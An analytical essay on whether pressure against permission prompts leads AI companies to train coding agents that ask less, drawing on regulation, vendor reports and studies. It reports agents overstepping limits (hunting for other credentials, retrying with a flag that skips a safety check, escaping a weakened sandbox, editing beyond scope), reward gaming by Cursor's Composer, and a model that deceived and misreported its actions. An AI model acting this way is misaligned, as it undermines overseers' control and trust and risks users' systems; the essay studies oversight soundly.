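Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like these.

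That would give outsiders much better access than they had for one recent review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR, an independent evaluator. They relied entirely on the internal version of that report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. Still, a reviewer who sees only the company's account can check its reasoning more easily than its facts. METR expects different terms in the future.

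### What laws and guidelines require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets human oversight requirements only for AI systems the law classifies as high-risk. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for listed uses such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally qualify, but one that fixes bugs on a shop's website normally wouldn't.

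The article requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to override or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting.

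Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two qualified people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A system whose overseer approved 300 prompts without reading them would fit that purpose poorly, even if the overseer could have refused each one.

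In its February study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argued that rules that require approval of every action would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. It said policy should focus instead on whether people can monitor agents and step in effectively. It concluded that effective oversight would take new tools for monitoring agents after release and new ways for people and agents to manage risk together.

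The evidence on unread prompts supports the first part of that argument. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in avoiding a rule that would make its agents stop constantly. The ability to step in is only useful if someone is paying attention or an alarm alerts them, so requiring only a stop button could result in as little real oversight as requiring 300 approvals.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society, takes a position between requiring approval for everything and letting people step in when they choose. Its companion report on agents says that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends structured oversight, in which people make decisions at points chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

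A person can make these decisions by approving one dangerous action before it runs, monitoring the agent as it works, or reviewing many low-risk actions together afterwards with help from AI. The report cites a Singapore government framework that calls for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and anything the user has said requires permission. For the online shop, that would mean a prompt before deleting the customer database but not before running the tests.

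The Consensus treats stopping and undoing as separate requirements. The controls for stopping an agent should be beyond the agent's reach. The Consensus also points to proposals for an "undo stack", which would group an agent's actions so that someone could reverse them together. This could help a developer who discovers in the morning that an overnight run went wrong hours earlier, but it couldn't undo the leak of a password.

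The report also recommends relaxing approval requirements only as agents show that they are reliable. Anthropic tested for months before it changed Claude Code's default, but those tests measured the reviewer across many users and artificial cases. They can't show how well it will protect a particular company's systems. Under the Consensus, deployers should choose the combination of checks that suits their own work, and someone who has never opened Claude Code's settings hasn't made that choice.

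## Whether the pressure reaches the training of models

Users, administrators and vendors can make an agent stop less often without changing the model it runs on. The last part of the claim is that AI companies also train the models themselves to stop less often because users dislike interruptions. If so, turning the permission prompts back on wouldn't fully undo the change.

### Permission prompts and the model's own questions

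Suppose a developer asks an agent to free up space on a web server. The agent tries to run a command that deletes a folder of old uploads, and the software shows a permission prompt because no rule allows the command. The agent could instead have asked whether customers still needed the files. That question would appear only if the model wrote it instead of making a tool call.

Bypass mode would remove the software's permission prompts, while retraining could make the model itself less likely to ask before acting. Either change alone would leave the other check in place. If a developer loses both checks, they may first learn of a problem from a customer's complaint.

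Most of Claude Code's own questions aren't requests for permission. Anthropic's February study found that on complex tasks Claude Code pauses to ask more often than users interrupt it, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists the reasons. Claude paused to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for a missing password or other access in 12%, and to get approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. A model trained to ask less would therefore make more design choices by itself, and permission prompts rarely cover those.

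The model's questions are also less dependable than prompts. Software shows a prompt whenever a rule requires one, but a model can fail to ask even when instructed to. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) gave Claude Code an instruction file requiring approval before it changed function signatures, which define the inputs a piece of code accepts. In a single run of two small tasks, it made two such changes without asking.

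### The argument in three premises

The argument that user pressure reaches training depends on three premises:

1. AI companies know that users dislike interruptions.
2. That dislike affects what the companies reward in training.
3. The trained models ask less and do more on their own authority.

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise for permission prompts. Anthropic describes auto mode as a balance between avoiding harm and "users' desire not to be interrupted". But the complaints vendors quote are mostly about approving routine commands, and someone tired of approving `ls` may still want to be asked which database to change.

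Developers seem to want agents to ask some questions. Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two preferred it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened. Shukla and colleagues also cite work by Jieyu Zhou and colleagues in which 81% of 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task. An AI company that trained its models never to ask would go against the preferences of many of these people.

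The second premise holds only if users' reactions get into the training data, which customers can limit. For example, OpenAI offers eligible customers who build on its models an arrangement called Zero Data Retention. The accounts in Anthropic's study of harm had all opted in to letting the company train on their data, but that doesn't show which behavior the training rewards.

These choices could also skew the user reactions that reach training. Before sharing code, one developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues considers whether an AI company could train on it. If cautious people share less, the reactions used in training will come disproportionately from less cautious people.

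### User feedback as a reward

The most direct route is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that scores a model's behavior and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Cursor sells a coding tool and also trains a model for it, called Composer. In Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor's researchers explain how they use customers' reactions as part of the score:

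1. Customers use the current version of Composer, and Cursor records how they respond.
2. Cursor converts those responses, from interactions containing billions of tokens (short pieces of text), into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model to earn more reward.
4. It tests the new version for unexpected problems and releases it if the results are good.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. In a comparison using Composer 1.5, the method made the agent's edits stay in the project 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

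Cursor's account establishes the second premise for one company, at least in the broad sense that users' reactions change the model. An annoyed reply to an unnecessary question could easily count as a dissatisfied follow-up, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether such replies did, or mention approvals of permission prompts as a source of reward.

Cursor reports one effect of training on clarifying questions, and it was the opposite of the one claimed. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so a bad edit could lower the score, but a question couldn't because there was no code to judge. Composer began asking questions to put off risky edits. Cursor changed the reward because Composer would otherwise have ended up editing far less often.

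A simplified example shows why such details matter. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1, and *q* is the chance that the edit is good. The average reward for editing is then:

*q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

If a question earns nothing, the model does better by asking whenever *q* is below 50%. Other scoring rules would move that point:

| How the reward treats a question | The model does better by asking when the edit's chance of being good is below |
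|---|---|
| No points either way | 50% |
| A penalty of 0.4 because users find questions annoying | 30% |
| The same penalty, plus the reward for a later edit that is 90% likely to be good | 70% |

The second row matches the claim. The reward includes users' irritation, and the model goes ahead with edits that are more likely to be bad than good. In the third row, users are just as irritated, but the model asks more than it did at first because it is rewarded for the better edit that follows. The effect of user feedback on how often a model asks therefore depends on whether the company scores a question by the user's immediate reaction or by how the task turns out.

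Cursor says it wants Composer to clarify ambiguous requests and avoid over-eager edits. Cursor's account shows the share of responses with edits over time but not how many questions Composer asked, so Composer may now ask more or fewer questions than it did before the problem began.

Longer tasks will change user feedback. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return every few hours and judge a complete result, which should give a model more credit for a question that prevented a mistake. But if the user is away, an unanswered question could delay the work for hours, and people may react much more strongly to that than to a brief interruption.

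Users' reactions also influence Composer less directly. A talk on Composer summarized by AI Engineer (2026) describes how user feedback and online metrics inform the tests Cursor uses and the harder problems it trains Composer on. A complaint that the agent stops too often could influence training this way without being used as a reward for a particular response.

### Training tasks with nobody to ask

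AI companies also train coding models on artificial tasks that a computer can score. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many of these as for Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working project that has a large set of tests. The model being trained then has to rebuild the feature and earns a reward if the tests pass.

In a task like this, asking a question is rewarded only if the model then writes code that passes the tests. If the instructions are unclear, a guess might lead to passing code, whereas no user is there to answer a question. Over many thousands of tasks, a model could learn to make an assumption and carry on. This is an inference from how the scoring works, since Cursor doesn't say whether the agent can ask questions during these tasks.

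If the inference is right, this training would make models ask fewer questions even if every user enjoyed answering them. Companies have another reason to leave people out of training tasks because people are hard to imitate. Jackson and colleagues say that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating its user, and that models built to play the user introduce their own errors. A drop in questions after such training would therefore be poor evidence of user pressure.

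Some cases in Anthropic's incident log look like the behavior of a model that had learned to value finishing over asking. When one agent couldn't log in to a service partway through a task, it began searching the computer for other credentials instead of asking for access. Another agent's attempt to release software failed a safety check, so the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic calls this behavior overeager but doesn't attribute it to any particular kind of training.

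Artificial tasks could also teach a model to ask. A company could leave out of a task a fact that the model can't discover for itself, provide a simulated user who knows it, and give no reward for a lucky guess. Whether training on artificial tasks makes a model defer less depends on how many of them are like this.

### Instructions to keep working

AI companies also publish instructions that developers can give a model to keep it working without checking in. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends one that describes the model as an autonomous senior engineer. The instruction tells the model to make reasonable assumptions and not to end its turn with clarifying questions "unless truly blocked".

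The same instructions tell the model to stop at once and ask the user if it notices unexpected changes it didn't make. They also forbid git commands that destroy work unless the user has requested or approved them. OpenAI wanted the model to ask fewer questions about how to do its work, but still to ask when someone else's work could be damaged.

OpenAI refined these instructions using internal tests of several qualities, including a bias for action. It advises people who test the model to increase the model's autonomy, but adds that more clarification may be desirable in actual use. A company that chooses its models and instructions mainly by test scores may end up with an agent that asks less often than its customers want.

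The instructions don't change the model itself. They work only while they are in its input, and a developer can delete them. They could have a lasting effect if OpenAI trained a model with them in its input and the model kept the habit without them, but the guide doesn't say that OpenAI trains models this way.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says the company designed its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, to be a better collaborator, which makes it more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption when the answer could materially change the result. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the month after Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code.

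OpenAI expected that some developers would find this annoying. The guide includes advice on "unnecessary approval pauses" and several instructions that make Astra more persistent. One is to finish all the reversible work it can before requesting approval, so that the user has a concrete result to review. This could reduce approval fatigue without removing the important decision, since the user would judge one finished change instead of many steps toward it. Another instruction, that the model doesn't need permission for anything the task strongly implies, is riskier because a model can easily read too much into a request, as the misses in auto mode show.

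User pressure does not always lead a company to train its models to ask less. OpenAI knew that users disliked frequent prompts, but it still released GPT-6 Astra, which asks more questions than its predecessors, and left it to developers to reduce the number of questions.

Later models could still ask users fewer questions. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in November that making models "nice to work with" would be a priority for coming releases. That could mean fewer questions or, just as plausibly, fewer actions that nobody asked for.

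### What Hedwig learns from approvals

An agent can also learn to ask less without any change to the model. Hedwig, an experimental coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate program on the developer's computer uses the developer's decisions to learn when the agent should check in. This doesn't involve Anthropic's training, and another developer's copy would learn different habits.

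Hedwig scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has approved or rejected similar actions. In a demonstration, it silently approved actions that scored above 0.90. It also approved those between 0.20 and 0.90 but listed them for later inspection, and it stopped to ask about anything lower. After each of the developer's decisions, the program adjusts the weight of each feature.

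Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with invented histories for a cautious developer and a permissive one. Over the same 11 file changes, Hedwig checked in six times for the cautious developer and four times for the permissive one. This shows that Hedwig responds to a person's history. They ran the test only once and without real developers, so it doesn't show that people would be happy with the result.

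Hedwig treats an approval rate of 90% or more as a preference for fewer check-ins. Approval fatigue could make that inference wrong. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts on average, and both the careful and the careless reviewer in the earlier example approved about that share, so Hedwig would classify both as wanting fewer check-ins.

The scores could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a tired developer approves 97% of requests without reading them and rejects the rest for reasons unrelated to risk. The features would then not predict the developer's answer. With enough of these decisions, the features' weights would shrink toward zero, and every action, from correcting a spelling mistake to changing the login code, would score about 0.97, high enough for silent approval. The developer would then see fewer requests and have fewer chances to correct the program by rejecting one.

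Hedwig has some protection against this. It enforces the developer's fixed rules before it uses the score, and keeps some checks on structurally important changes even for trusting developers. It also records how carefully people review changes, and lets them see what it has learned and revoke part of it.

An AI company that trained a model on the same approvals could make the same mistake for everyone who used the model, including people who had read every prompt. Those users would have no list of learned preferences to inspect. Cursor's measure of whether an edit stays in the project is probably a better guide to what people want, because they have had time to notice and fix problems. But developers who are too tired to read prompts may not read the code either.

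### Why fewer prompts create demand for restraint

Removing permission prompts also gives AI companies a reason to train models that overreach less, since fewer users will be there to reject an action that goes too far.

Some of the developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed had seen agents do more than they were asked. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it also changed others. Another found that an agent with full permissions sometimes created extra files and edited the project's introductory document. Neither agent had broken a technical limit, so stricter permissions might not have helped unless the developers had guessed what to forbid, but a model that better understood what they had asked for would have helped.

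Overreach can also bring the interruptions back, because repeated blocks return Claude Code to permission prompts and end the agent's turn in Codex. Customers who want long unattended runs therefore also need a model that doesn't keep attempting things they didn't authorize. Their demand might lead a company to train its model to ask fewer questions, but it also gives the company a reason to train the model not to overreach.

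OpenAI says its protections against unauthorized actions by GPT-6 Astra included training the model to respect safety and security boundaries. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, covers tests of whether it respects warnings and decisions by Auto-review. It also describes an attempt to forecast misbehavior by simulating the company's own Codex traffic, which is one way records of everyday use can become a test.

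Anthropic turned 52 overreaching actions from real sessions into a test for auto mode's reviewer and plans to collect more. It also documented the same overeager behavior in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Testing for overreach doesn't train a model to avoid it, but it lets a company hold back a model that does badly.

*GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in September to cancel the model's planned October release after internal tests. The model had acted deceptively, taken actions without the user's permission and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards for scope, authorization and reporting.

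Cancelling a flagship model is expensive, so the cancellation is much better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a statement of principle. But it also shows that training can produce a model that overreaches against the company's wishes, even though OpenAI had trained a recent predecessor to respect boundaries. Cross doesn't report what caused the behavior.

Measured overreach fell sharply across some of Anthropic's 2026 models. Help Net Security reported in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

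Users' experience may not match the tests. Mowshowitz says mission creep is common with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. He suggests this is because the model is very good at producing what an automated grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one commentator's impression, but if he is right, the overreach comes from how OpenAI scores the model and not from users who are tired of prompts.

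THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft shows what the company intends but not how its current models behave.

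### Comparing one release with the next

The third premise, that trained models ask less and do more on their own authority, is still mostly an inference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have each described how often their models ask or what makes them ask, but these accounts don't compare successive models on equally difficult tasks. Claude Code's longest runs have grown smoothly across releases, which makes a sudden change in any one model less likely, but gradual changes in either training or how people use the agent could explain that growth.

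Simply counting questions could give the wrong answer. Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and people tend to give better models harder work. In this invented example, the newer model asks less at each level of difficulty but more overall:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks in which the model asks a question | 5% | 4% |
| Hard tasks in which the model asks a question | 12% | 10% |
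| Share of tasks that are hard | 20% | 60% |
| All tasks in which the model asks a question | 6.4% | 7.6% |

A fair comparison would give each new model the same tasks, tools and instructions. Some requests would be clear, and others would lack a fact that only the user knew, such as which customers' files the agent could delete. The instructions need particular care because Claude Code's auto mode discourages clarifying questions and OpenAI warns that an unclear line in a project's files can make GPT-6 Astra pause. OpenAI suggests having the model name the file and quote the instruction that made it stop, which would help researchers exclude those cases.

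They would also need to measure overreach on the same tasks, because a fall in questions can be good or bad:

| | Overreach falls | Overreach rises |
|---|---|---|
| **The model asks fewer questions** | It has become better at working out what users want | It acts in cases where it used to ask |
| **The model asks more questions** | It has become more cautious | It asks about the wrong things |

Only fewer questions together with more overreach would clearly support the worry behind the claim. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described what this could look like. After he refused several of Codex's requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limits he had set.

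Even that result wouldn't show that user pressure was the cause, since training on tasks where the model has nobody to ask could produce the same pattern. To separate the two causes, an AI company could train two copies of a model that differed only in whether users' reactions to questions counted toward the reward. If the copy trained on those reactions asked fewer necessary questions, user pressure would have affected the model through training. Cursor already records users' reactions and can produce a new version of Composer in about five hours, so it could run this experiment more easily than most AI companies.
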